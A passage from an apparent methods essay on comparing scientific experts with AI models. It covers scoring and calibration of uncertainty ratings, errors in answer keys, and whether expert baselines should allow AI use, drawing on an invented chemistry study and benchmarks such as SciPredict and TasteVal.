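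Payment can easily reward dishonest ratings. For example, an evaluator might pay one dollar times the stated probability for each correct answer. A chemist who believes an answer has a 60% chance of being right then expects 36 cents from writing 60% and 60 cents from writing 100%. A bonus for good calibration has a different weakness, because a chemist who is right about half the time can earn it by writing 50% on every form. Under a proper scoring rule, people do best on average by reporting what they believe. The classical model's weights have this property when there are many questions. The reef study had not established whether its scores did, but participants knew they would be judged on accuracy, calibration and the width of their ranges, which makes the scores harder to game.

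Letting experts decline to answer is also a problem, because they decline at different levels of confidence. One chemist might leave a blank at 40% confidence while another guesses at 10%. Counting blanks as wrong discourages people from declining honestly, and excluding blanks rewards people for avoiding hard tasks. It is better to ask everyone for a best guess and a probability, then ask separately whether they would rely on the answer. The evaluator can then treat every answer below, say, 50% as declined, and apply the same rule to the model.

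### A form for the invented study

Each invented chemist could fill in this form after every spectrum:

| Field | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Name the single most likely compound, including its mirror-image form if it has one. | The probability needs one exact claim to refer to. |
| Runner-up | Which other compound fits the spectrum best? | It prompts the chemist to look for a mistake, and shows which alternative was closest. |
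| Probability | From 0 to 100%, how likely is it that your first answer is correct? | The evaluator can compare it with how often such answers are right. |
| Enough information | Could anyone identify the compound from this spectrum alone? If not, what is missing? | It separates gaps in the data from gaps in the chemist's knowledge. |
| Difficulty | Of ten chemists who interpret spectra every week, how many would get this right in the time allowed? | A number is clearer than "hard", and the evaluator can check it roughly against the other chemists' results. |
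| Purity | Give the lowest and highest plausible values, your best estimate, and how likely the range is to contain the true value (50 to 100%). | These are the four steps for a numerical estimate. |
| Reliance | Would you report this compound to a client without another test? | It records when a chemist would decline, without losing the guess. |
| Recognition | Did you recognise this spectrum or find it online? | A remembered or published match is not an interpretation. |
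| Lock | Save and continue. You cannot change your answers afterwards. | It protects the ratings from hindsight. |

Experts give the runner-up before the probability because asking people to consider how they might be wrong has improved estimates in several of the experiments that Mandel and colleagues review. The purity field should define "best estimate" as the value that the true purity is equally likely to be above or below. Cooke and colleagues point out that without a definition, people can't tell whether a "best guess" means the average, the middle value or the most likely one.

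The form should also reject a best estimate outside the expert's own range. In Mandel and colleagues' first two experiments, about a quarter of the sets of estimates were incomplete or contradictory. The share fell to 11% in the third, where the researchers reminded people how the numbers should relate.

In their guide, Hemming and colleagues advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face elicitation. If each spectrum counts as one question and each purity estimate as another, ten spectra would make 20 questions, before counting the other fields. Asking about purity for only five of the ten would reduce that to 15.

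## What do uncertainty ratings show when experts and models are compared?

After the chemists lock their answers, the evaluator can check the probabilities they gave for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Chemists can be well calibrated just by giving their overall success rate as the probability for every answer, but such ratings have no discrimination, so a laboratory couldn't use them to decide which answers to double-check.

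To draw a calibration curve, the evaluator groups the answers by stated probability and plots the share of correct answers in each group against that probability. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Splitting the 120 invented attempts into ten groups would leave only about 12 in each, so three or four groups are more sensible.

### Scoring a stated probability

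The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it is right and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is wrong, so a chemist who gets eight out of ten such answers right averages 0.16.

The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a chemist believes an answer has a probability q of being right but writes p. The expected score is

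q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the chemist can't change the second term by writing a different number. If the chemist's true belief is 60%, writing 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, writing 80% gives 0.28, and writing 100% gives 0.40. A score based on the unsquared gap would reward exaggeration, as would paying a dollar times the stated probability for each correct answer.

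The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate term.

To calculate them, the evaluator again groups the answers by stated probability. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its share of right answers. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share. Both averages give larger groups more weight. The base-rate term is the overall share of right answers times the overall share of wrong answers.

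Suppose the invented chemists rate their confidence at 80% on 60 of their attempts and get 45 right, then rate it at 30% on the other 60 and get 21 right, for the usual total of 66. The invented model rates its confidence at 90% on all 40 tasks and gets 26 right.

| | Chemists | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% |
| Calibration error | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| Discrimination | 0.04 | 0 |
| Base-rate term | 0.2475 | 0.2275 |
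| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The model is right more often than the chemists but has a worse Brier score. If it rated every answer 65%, its calibration error would disappear and its score would fall to about 0.23. That would still be worse than the chemists' score, because identical ratings would not distinguish one answer from another.

When people rate their confidence in their own answers, a good Brier score does not mean they are good at the task. A chemist who got every spectrum wrong and gave 0% confidence each time would have a perfect score of 0. The evaluator therefore has to report accuracy alongside the Brier score.

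The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures discrimination alone. The evaluator picks a cutoff, such as 70%, and works out what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers have ratings above it. Plotting one share against the other for every cutoff gives the curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ratings unrelated to correctness give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. The invented chemists get 0.70, while the model gets 0.5 because it rates everything the same. The area depends only on the order of the ratings, so it also works for scales from 1 to 5.

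### What SciPredict did

*SciPredict*, mostly the work of researchers at the company Scale AI, includes ratings of this kind from scientists and 15 models on 405 tasks. One task is to say whether white-faced or brown capuchin monkeys are more tolerant of each other and better at opening puzzle boxes. The correct answer is brown capuchins for both. About 40% of the tasks are multiple choice, 32% need a written answer and 28% need a number.

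The paper does not say how many experts took part in the baseline. The percentages whose highest degree was a doctorate, a master's or a bachelor's (74.4%, 17.9% and 7.7%) are consistent with 39 people, who would have attempted about ten tasks each. The published counts for each rating add up to 405, so apparently only one expert attempted each task.

Experts answered each question, then answered it again after reading background facts that the task writers had collected. In both rounds they rated their confidence and the question's difficulty from 1 to 5. They also rated feasibility, meaning how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment.

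The experts were right on 82 tasks (20.2%) without the background facts and 85 (21.0%) with them. The models scored between 14.7% and 25.3% without the facts, which added about three percentage points on average. An expert who has already defended an answer may just repeat it when given the facts, as the expert did in the one full response that the paper prints. The models had no earlier answer to defend, so the experts' smaller gain does not mean that background knowledge helps people less.

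The paper's main finding about the ratings is that the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they rated tasks more feasible, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever ratings they gave. The detailed results fit this pattern less closely. This table gives the first-round accuracy and number of answers at each rating level for the experts and for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose figures are averages over three runs. A dash means two answers or fewer.

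| Rating | Experts, by confidence | Experts, by feasibility | GPT-5.2, by confidence | GPT-5.2, by feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% of 50 | 3% of 65 | – | – |
| 2 | 13% of 96 | 6% of 135 | 8% of 83 | 9% of 64 |
| 3 | 17% of 92 | 12% of 49 | – | 16% of 31 |
| 4 | 29% of 147 | 27% of 107 | 24% of 318 | 23% of 301 |
| 5 | 30% of 20 | 76% of 49 | – | 34% of about 7 |

The experts' feasibility ratings separate right answers from wrong ones well, but their confidence ratings don't. When experts were very confident, they were right 6 times out of 20. These counts give an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 for the experts' feasibility ratings and 0.62 for their confidence ratings. For GPT-5.2, the areas are 0.57 for feasibility and 0.58 for confidence. Chance could easily explain the difference between 0.62 and 0.58, so the experts' clear advantage over this model is in judging feasibility.

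The plain-language summary of *SciPredict* says that models "report similar confidence whether they're right or wrong". The experts' confidence differed only slightly more, averaging 3.4 when they were right and 2.9 when they were wrong, compared with 3.8 and 3.5 for GPT-5.2.

Calling the experts' ratings strongly calibrated, as the paper does, is also misleading because the ratings aren't probabilities. If the five levels stood for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the experts should have been right on 75% of the tasks they rated 4, but they were right on 27%. Their Brier score would be 0.21, worse than the 0.16 they would have got by assigning 20% to every task. The experts did well on the discrimination part of the score, which doesn't depend on which probabilities the levels stand for. It is about 0.05 for these ratings, but only 0.005 for their confidence ratings.

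### Does the experts' 80% hold up?

An average accuracy of 20% limits how many answers can have been in the top group. If there were only two levels, with accuracies of 5% and 80%, a fifth of the answers, or 81, would be in the top one, because 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. There were actually five levels, and only 49 answers, or 12% of the total, were in the top one. These included 37 of the 82 right answers. The 80% comes from the second round, in which the experts got 39 of the same 49 right.

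At the top rating, 37 of 49 answers were right (95% confidence interval about 62% to 85%), compared with 2 of 65 at the lowest (about 1% to 11%). Chance can't explain a difference this large, but the intervals treat every answer as independent. If four or five optimistic and unusually able experts gave most of the top ratings, the result would depend heavily on them, and the true uncertainty would be larger. The paper does not include a breakdown by expert, which would show whether this happened.

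A bigger concern is when the experts gave the rating. They appear to have rated feasibility only once, after writing both answers and reading the background facts, so the rating is not a forecast made before starting work. The number of tasks at each feasibility level is identical in both rounds, and the printed response has a single feasibility rating, which comes after the second answer.

The experts may also have been able to look things up. In the printed response, about a measurement from a particle collider, the expert predicts 0.4 and cites an earlier result from the same detector. The second version adds the figure numbers from the cited papers, which few people know by heart. The evaluators turned off web search so that the models couldn't find the original publications, but the paper does not mention an equivalent rule for the experts. Experts who found a closely related result,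 or even the original one, would have rated the question as feasible and also got it right. There is no evidence that anyone looked up an answer, but a future study could rule this out by stating its search rule and logging searches.

Accuracy on the lowest-rated tasks is also oddly low. Experts gave a 1 or 2 to 200 tasks and got 10 of them right. If 40% of those tasks were multiple choice, as in the whole set, guessing among four options would have got about 20 right. The multiple-choice share may be lower, because experts tended to rate the numerical tasks as least feasible. The task writers also made the wrong options plausible, and some questions had more than one correct option, so experts could do worse than chance. The late rating may also have reflected something the experts learned after answering, such as a background fact that contradicted their first answer.

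The pattern holds despite these caveats, and the experts' ratings also tracked the accuracy of models that never saw the ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 12% of the tasks that experts rated 1 and 48% of those they rated 5. Some outcomes are easier to predict than others, and the experts could identify many of the easier ones, at least after working on the question.

### Is the models' line really flat?

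Some models are more accurate on tasks they rate as more feasible. GPT-5.2's accuracy rises with each step in its feasibility ratings, from 9% to 34%. With the background facts, it was right on 54% of the few tasks it rated 5. Claude Opus 4.5, also with the background facts, was right on 21% of the tasks it rated 2 and 36% of those it rated 4. Accuracy rises much less steeply with these models' ratings than with the experts'.

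The models also used the scale differently from the experts, who used each feasibility level for at least 49 tasks. OpenAI's o3 rated 384 of the 405 tasks a 4, and Gemini 3 Pro never gave a 3. If a model gives almost every task the same rating, its accuracy at that level must be close to its overall accuracy, and the other levels have too few answers to show a trend. Such ratings still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, but the cause could be how the model uses the labels rather than a lack of information about which answers are right.

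The prompt may contribute. The models had to give the answer, the reasoning and all three ratings in one response, and the prompt described feasibility as the "practicality" of predicting the outcome without doing the experiment. It included no information about how hard the test was and no instruction to keep a 5 for the clearest cases. The experts could compare a question with others they had worked on, but the models presumably saw one at a time. The evaluators varied the settings that control randomness in the models' answers and found no significant effect on performance, but they report no test of other wordings for the ratings.

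An evaluator could try several alternatives cheaply:

- Ask for a percentage after telling the model that scientists get about one in five of these questions right.
- Show the model two tasks at a time and ask which outcome is easier to predict.
- Run each question ten times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence rating.

If none of these improved the area under the curve, that would be much stronger evidence that the models can't distinguish predictable outcomes from unpredictable ones. The experts should get the same percentage question, since their confidence ratings were not much good either.

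Some evidence suggests that the method of measuring confidence matters. In the neuroscience test by Luo and colleagues, both models and experts were more often right when they were more confident. Human Progress' *LLMs surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* quotes this finding from the paper's abstract. Luo and colleagues calculated each model's confidence from how much more probability it assigned to one version of an abstract than to the other, rather than asking it for a rating. The task was also easier, so the method is only one possible reason for the better result. SciPredict's evaluators asked models to state their confidence partly because companies often don't give outsiders access to a model's internal probabilities.

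It is also unclear whether newer models do better. The leaderboard for *SciPredict* lists only the 15 models in the paper, the newest of which dates from December 2025. The result is about a year old, so it shouldn't be quoted as a fact about current systems.

### When the answer key is uncertain

So far, every answer has counted as either right or wrong. But in science the ground truth can be uncertain, which lowers everyone's score and makes good uncertainty ratings look worse than they are.

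SciPredict's numerical tasks accept any answer within a range whose width the task writers chose. One question asks how much a treatment improved the damage score of injured rat tendons. The published averages differ by about 5 points, and the key accepts 4 to 6, a default margin the writers used because the original study reported no error. Another question, about how fast a light-sensitive electrode responds, has the answer 0.0022 ± 0.002 seconds, so the top of the accepted range is 21 times the bottom. For the collider question, the writers estimated the range of 0.25 to 0.40 from the pixels of a graph. The expert's answer of 0.4 is at the upper limit, so it would have been marked wrong if the writers had read that limit as slightly lower.

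Written answers have a similar problem. One question, about fear and dopamine in mice, has seven marking criteria, and an answer must meet all of them to count as correct. Experts met 36% of the criteria on average but got full marks on only 22% of the written tasks. Some answers they were confident in may have been marked wrong despite being mostly right.

The effect of errors in the key is easy to calculate. Suppose someone mislabelled 4 of the 40 samples in the invented study. A chemist who identified every compound correctly would score 90%. More generally, if a share e of the keys is wrong and nobody happens to give the same wrong answer as the key,

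measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − e).

If the answer key is wrong on 10% of questions (e = 10%), a strong chemist who is truly right 80% of the time scores 72%, and a weaker one who is right 50% of the time scores 45%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 27. On true-or-false questions it shrinks further, to 24 points (74% against 50%), because the weaker chemist more often gets a point for agreeing with a wrong key. An uncertain key can therefore make an expert and a model look closer in ability than they are, whichever is better.

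Mislabelled samples also make calibration look worse. A chemist who writes 90% and is right 90% of the time will score 81%, and so will look overconfident by nine points. Each correct answer on a mislabelled sample receives a Brier penalty of 0.81. But the ratings can also help find these samples. If three chemists independently name the same compound with 95% confidence and the key disagrees, the evaluator should test the sample again. The evaluator should do the same when the model confidently disagrees with the key, because checking only the experts' disagreements would raise only their score.

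When a panel's judgement is the ground truth, the answer key depends on who was on the panel. Ai2's *What's the BEST performance on your data?* is a tool for estimating the best score anyone could get on such a test. It is based on the fact that a few annotators decide each label, so even a model that knew exactly how people judge each item on average could not score 100%. Suppose 80% of all qualified chemists would prefer plan A to plan B, and the key is the majority vote of three of them. The vote favours A about 90% of the time, so a grader who always picks the plan most chemists prefer scores only 90% on such items. If the profession is split 60 to 40, the best possible score falls to 65%. A difference of a few points between experts and a model then means little, unless the evaluator has enough items and a larger panel.

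SciPredict uses measured outcomes instead of votes, but repeating the same experiment might give a different result. The paper does not estimate what a perfect forecaster would score, so it is hard to say how poor the experts' 20% is. It would be half the achievable score if the ceiling were 40%, but less than a quarter if the ceiling were 90%.

### When to trust, defer or run the experiment

The experts and the models are both wrong about four times in five here. Uncertainty ratings can still make their predictions useful, because a laboratory can use the ratings to choose which predictions to act on.

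Suppose an experiment costs $10,000 to run, and skipping it because of a wrong prediction costs $30,000. Skipping saves money on average when the chance of error times $30,000 is less than $10,000, so the prediction has to be more than 67% likely to be right. The experts' predictions were accurate enough only at the top feasibility level, where 76% were right. Skipping those 49 experiments would save $490,000, and the 12 wrong predictions would cost $360,000, for a net gain of $130,000. But if the true accuracy were 62%, the bottom of the confidence interval, about 19 predictions would be wrong and the laboratory would lose $80,000. GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as the experts overall, but its predictions weren't reliable enough to act on at any level of its own first-round ratings.

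A laboratory can also use experts' feasibility ratings to choose between an expert's prediction and a model's. On the 249 tasks that experts rated 1 to 3, they were right on 16, while Claude Opus 4.5 was right on about 41. Both were right on 27% of tasks rated 4, and the experts were far ahead on tasks rated 5. Using the model's answers for ratings 1 to 3 and the experts' for 4 and 5 would have got about 107 tasks right, or 26%, compared with 20% for the experts alone and 23% for the model alone. This rule would need testing on new tasks, because it was chosen and evaluated using the same data. The model's answers would still be wrong on about five in six of the low-rated tasks, so the laboratory would still need to run those experiments. The predictions might at most help it decide which to run first.

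## What does the comparison measure when experts may or may not use AI?

A laboratory combines human and AI judgment when it takes some predictions from its experts and others from a model. Many scientists also combine them when they ask a model for help partway through a task. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether baseline participants may use AI, and that decision changes what the comparison measures.

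### Four conditions and six comparisons

Experts can work with neither the internet nor AI, with the internet only, or with both. The fourth condition is the model working alone. In the invented study, chemists score 55% with the internet and 72% when they also have AI, and the model alone scores 65%. Suppose they would score 50% with neither. Each pair of conditions then answers a different question:

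| Comparison | What the difference measures | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with the internet, against experts with neither | The value of search | +5 points |
| Experts with AI and the internet, against experts with the internet | Uplift from AI | +17 points |
| Experts with AI and the internet, against experts with neither | Search and AI together | +22 points |
| Model alone, against experts with neither | Knowledge and reasoning without outside help, if the model has no search either | +15 points |
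| Model alone, against experts with the internet | Whether the model could replace experts who work without AI | +10 points |
| Model alone, against experts with AI and the internet | What a laboratory loses by leaving the experts out | −7 points |

An evaluator who gives one group AI and the other group nothing would report 22 points of uplift here, but 5 of those points come from search. The last two rows show how the same data can support opposite headlines about the model and experts.

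The 72% also doesn't show how the chemists used the AI. Suppose they have the same model and it gives them the same answers as when it works alone, so its suggestion is right on 78 of the 120 attempts and wrong on 42. The chemists could reach 86 right answers by accepting all 78 right suggestions and correcting 8 of the wrong ones, which would mean they mostly copy. They could also get there by overruling 18 right suggestions and correcting 26 wrong ones, which would mean they know a lot that the model doesn't but trust it too little. To tell which happened, the evaluator has to record the model's suggestion and the chemist's final answer for every attempt.

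The chemists' 7-point advantage over the model alone means 70 more correct identifications per 1,000 spectra. At 20 minutes per spectrum, the chemists would spend about 333 hours, or nearly five hours for each extra correct answer. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which concerns engineering workflows, warns against presenting human review as free. Five hours may be worth spending if a wrong identification ruins a month of synthesis, but far too much if someone will check the compound anyway.

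### AI for the code, but not for the science

*TasteVal* (October 2026) bars experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results because it is meant to measure "experimental taste", meaning skill at those two things. Its eight tasks come from AI research, and one example is improving how a model learns from a fixed dataset.

In each attempt, either a human expert or the model under test acts as the Researcher and describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Researcher reads the report and decides what to try next.

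Further rules keep the two roles apart. The Researcher never sees the Coder's code. One automated monitor rejects experiment descriptions that specify low-level code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Another rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests a next step. How fast or how well a person programs therefore has little effect on their performance.

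Each attempt, whether by a person or a model, was limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, within 120 hours overall. Before starting, each of the 24 experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, knowing only roughly what problem they would get. The eight tasks had an average of three human attempts each, and the best attempt at each task became its expert baseline.

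The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model reaches it in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached expert-level results with less than half the computing. Its final improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution was only 1.14 times the expert baseline's (1.01 to 1.31).

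The best-attempt rule favours the experts because the model's result is an average over six runs per task. The confidence interval treats the experts' attempts as fixed, so it leaves out how much the baseline would change with different experts. *TasteVal* also estimated the 2.30 indirectly, by comparing Opus 5.5 with an older model, Opus 5.0, and converting the result using models that it could measure against both Opus 5.0 and the experts.

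Splitting the work between two roles could handicap one side. The evaluators checked this for models by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and its multiplier barely changed (0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder). They did not run the same check with people, who may depend more on seeing their own code and data. The monitor rejected 5.6 experiment descriptions per run from the experts and only 0.5 from Opus 5.5, usually because the experts gave too little detail. Rejections used no computing time and became rarer as the experts got used to the system. The experts also asked many more questions about the Coder's progress, with a median of 28 per run. These differences suggest that the set-up suited people less than models, but they don't show that it lowered the experts' scores.

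The experts could use AI to write code but not for advice, so the result doesn't show what they could do if they discussed each experiment with Opus 5.5, which is the realistic alternative in many laboratories. Experts and AI models might complement each other. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

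### Novices with AI against experts without it

A stricter rule forbids AI for the whole task but allows the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to their control group and their experts in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The main participants were 57 novices, who worked on eight sets of biology tasks. Novices in the control group also had to avoid the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results. The other novices could use several leading models from 2025 as much as they liked.

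The headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls is based on an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% for the controls and just over 17% for novices with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The difference between the two measures matters more when accuracy is higher. In the invented study, going from 55% to 72% more than doubles the odds of a right answer, but the chemists get less than a third more answers right.

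Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. For three of those four sets, the published scores include:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% | 41% (average) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% | – |
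| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25% | 33% | 49% (best) |

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on these tests, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time. The novice scores in the table come from only ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology or film.

The two groups differed in both training and tools, because the experts had no AI. The result therefore doesn't show that novices with AI would beat experts with AI. On the pathogen test, novices with AI scored almost exactly the same as the models' average alone. An expert with the same models could get about that score by copying their answers, and a higher one by catching some of their mistakes.

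On the molecular biology test, the novices scored about half as high as the best model alone, so they must often have rejected its correct answers or failed to obtain them. Most participants with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Specialist knowledge should help most with choosing between such answers, which is a reason to expect experts with AI to do better.

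Experts don't always do better with AI. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Chan on creative work. Non-experts who asked a model for feedback came closer to expert quality. Experts did worse when the model wrote the draft, because they stayed too close to it. Evaluators therefore have to test experts with AI to know how they perform with it.

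Zhang and colleagues asked whether AI gives untrained people skills that used to require years of training. Experts without AI are a sensible reference point for that question, because their results show how much the training was worth before AI was available. On one task, where every novice received the key paper at the start, the two groups did about equally well (58% without AI and 53% with it). Perhaps a good part of the uplift on other tasks came from AI helping novices find the right information. This is only weak evidence, because the human version of that task was accidentally missing part of the instructions.

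### Doctors with unlimited time

Physicians had more generous conditions in HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of clinical work. They had unlimited time and web access and scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a workspace that adds features such as a search of peer-reviewed medical sources.

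Outside that workspace, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, which reduced its lead over the physicians from 15.3 points to 4.4. According to the article, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the clinical set-up and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. The choice of cases probably worked against the models, since about a third came from doctors who were trying to find the models' weaknesses.

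The Decoder mentions no rule on whether the physicians could use AI. If they could, their score of 43.7 may partly reflect help from a chatbot, and the gap no longer compares a model with unaided doctors. This is a real possibility, because the article also cites a 2026 survey in which 72% of US doctors said they used AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier. Saying that participants had "web access" is no longer enough, because it leaves unclear whether they could use AI.

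Models have since improved. In a separate evaluation, *InclusionMed* (2026) reports scores of 56.5 to 74.0 for GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark, depending on the medical specialty. A score for physicians using GPT-5.4 would already be out of date, but an unaided physician score from earlier in the year is probably still about right, since doctors' own knowledge changes slowly.

### When everyone has AI

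Some studies give AI to all their human participants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a planning exercise in which six teams each paired a PhD biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in the topic and three were generalists. All six teams used Mythos 5 and had 16 hours to write a research plan on a problem in plant biology. Independent experts graded the plans.

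Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. Anthropic suggests that access to the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". This may be true, but nobody measured the difference without the model. The generalists might have matched the specialists anyway if the task rewarded clear planning more than knowledge of the topic. The skilled AI users, who each made up half of a team, may also have differed from team to team.

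The result could also be due to chance. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two places in one out of five such exercises. The result is consistent with the model erasing the value of specialist knowledge, but also with specialists keeping a modest advantage that six teams are too few to reveal.

With no unaided group to compare against, the graders estimated how long the plans would have taken without AI tools. Their estimates ranged from 40 to 95 working days and averaged 72.5. If 16 hours is two working days, the average implies that the teams worked about 36 times as fast. If the graders meant days of work for one person, the two-person teams spent four such days and the ratio is about 18. Both ratios are estimates rather than measurements, because a grader looking at a finished plan can't see how a team without AI would have reached it.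 Such a team might also have written a shorter plan that was just as useful.

Estimates like these can vary widely even among people who did the work. Buck and colleagues asked the experts in their AI-assisted climate assessment how much the AI had sped them up. Just over half said two to three times, while 31% said more than ten times. They estimated that a comparable task without AI would take from 100 to over 200 person-hours. Because no group worked without AI, it is also unclear whether AI narrowed what people considered. In the same survey, 31% agreed that the AI's draft had anchored their thinking and 23% disagreed.

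A few unaided teams would help with all of these questions. In the plant biology exercise, three specialist and three generalist teams without AI would show whether specialist knowledge mattered and how far the model closed the gap between the two groups. Sixteen hours might be too short for them to finish, but graders could score their work at that point and again after a week. The same system card describes a separate chemistry trial in which seven chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. In a group of three, one unusually good or bad chemist can change the average a lot, but that is still better than asking graders to imagine how an unaided group would have done.

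### Aided experts against the model alone

An evaluator can also compare people who use AI with AI systems working alone. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a competition in which 29 teams worked on data science problems over ten days in October 2025 and could use any AI tools. The organisers later ran several AI systems on the same problems and estimated where each would have ranked. This design can show whether people with AI tools do better than AI alone, but not how much the tools helped them. The teams could also submit up to 100 times per challenge, so part of any human advantage could come from trying more often.

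Some results labelled simply "human baseline" come from experts who were allowed to use AI. For *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD attempted four papers, with three attempts per paper. They could use assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. OpenAI's o1 was ahead at first, but the best human attempts overtook it after 24 hours of work. The result shows that researchers with the AI tools of early 2025 did better than o1 working alone, but not how they would have done without those tools.

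The same rule would have a very different effect now, because a participant could give the whole paper to an agent far better than o1 and submit whatever it produced. The evaluator would record this as human performance, though the agent would have done most of the work. An evaluator who repeats such a study should at least run the permitted AI tools alone, to find out what a participant could score by copying their output.

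### Should a fair baseline include AI?

The best argument for allowing AI is that scientists use it. A chemist who consults a model every day would be working under unusual conditions in a study that forbids it. People may also have stopped practising skills that they now leave to AI, so an unaided baseline collected in 2026 could be lower than one from the same profession in 2022. *Between Spark and Silicon* makes a similar argument about software, that a fair baseline should let people keep their ordinary tools because removing them can give the new system an artificial advantage.

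Kulveit and colleagues argue that the choice also affects which systems companies build. If the usual test compares a model alone with a person alone, developers have a reason to optimise for replacing people. Tests of people and AI working together would reward other qualities, such as asking good questions and admitting uncertainty. They cite evidence that a model that is more accurate alone can be a worse partner, because people find it harder to predict. A laboratory that uses solo scores to choose an AI assistant for its chemists could therefore pick the wrong one. But Kulveit and colleagues don't want to abandon solo tests, which they say measure something different.

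The main argument against allowing AI is that the baseline then includes some of what the evaluator is trying to measure. Suppose a new model scores 80% alone in the invented study, and the chemists copy all of its answers. Their aided score rises from 72% to 80%, although they have learned no chemistry. The old model trailed the experts by 7 points, and the new one ties with them only because they copied it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing job candidates who can use AI, acknowledges a related problem: its results apply to a model version that will be replaced. An unaided baseline lasts longer, so it is better for tracking how models change from year to year.

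Allowing AI means the test also measures skill at using AI. A senior chemist who writes poor prompts may score below a student who writes good ones, and the average for "experts" will depend on how many of each took part. An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving everyone the same tool and training them on it first. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of a data science task, fixed the model for all participants and collected full logs of how they used it. Letting people choose their own tools is closer to real work but makes the results harder to explain.

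Neither allowing nor banning AI is fair for every purpose, so I think the evaluator should choose the rule to suit the decision the comparison will inform. A laboratory whose chemists already use AI gains little from learning that a model beats chemists without it. It should compare the model alone with the chemists and their usual AI, and record the hours each takes. A safety assessor who wants to know whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise needs experts without AI, since otherwise their score would also reflect the model's knowledge. These experts should keep everything else they normally use, including the internet and specialist software, and should get some practice at working without AI.

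When the budget allows, the evaluator should collect expert scores both with and without AI. The same experts can supply both by working first without AI and then with it, provided they obey the ban in the first round. AI tools belong among the resources that McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to disclose. The report should also name the version, since "with AI" meant o1-era assistants in early 2025 and much stronger ones by the end of 2026.

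## What can be learned by having experts work first without AI and then with it?

Even a full record of the AI's suggestions and the chemists' final answers can't show which answers the AI rescued and which it ruined, because the chemists' own first answers are missing. A staged design, in which the same expert does each task under one rule and then again under another, supplies them. Each task in the invented study would go like this:

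1. The chemist studies the spectrum with internet search but no generative AI, names a compound and gives the probability that it is right.
2. The software locks the answer and the probability.
3. Access to a named AI system opens, and the software records what the AI suggests.
4. The chemist keeps or changes the answer and gives a new probability.

SciPredict's second round had the same form, but it gave the experts background facts instead of AI.

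### Corrected and spoiled answers

A corrected answer is wrong at first and right at the end, and a spoiled answer is the reverse. Suppose the invented chemists corrected 26 answers and spoiled 6, which took them from 66 right answers out of 120 (55%) to 86 (72%). Because the software also recorded the AI's suggestions, the evaluator can see where those changes came from:

| First answer | AI's suggestion | Attempts | Right at the end |
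|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | 48 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 | 2 |
| All attempts | | 120 | 86 |

These chemists accepted 24 of the 30 AI suggestions that would have corrected their wrong answers, but they also gave up 6 of the 18 right answers that the AI contradicted. If they had judged every suggestion correctly, they would have finished with 98 right answers (82%), so better training in using the AI might help as much as a better model.

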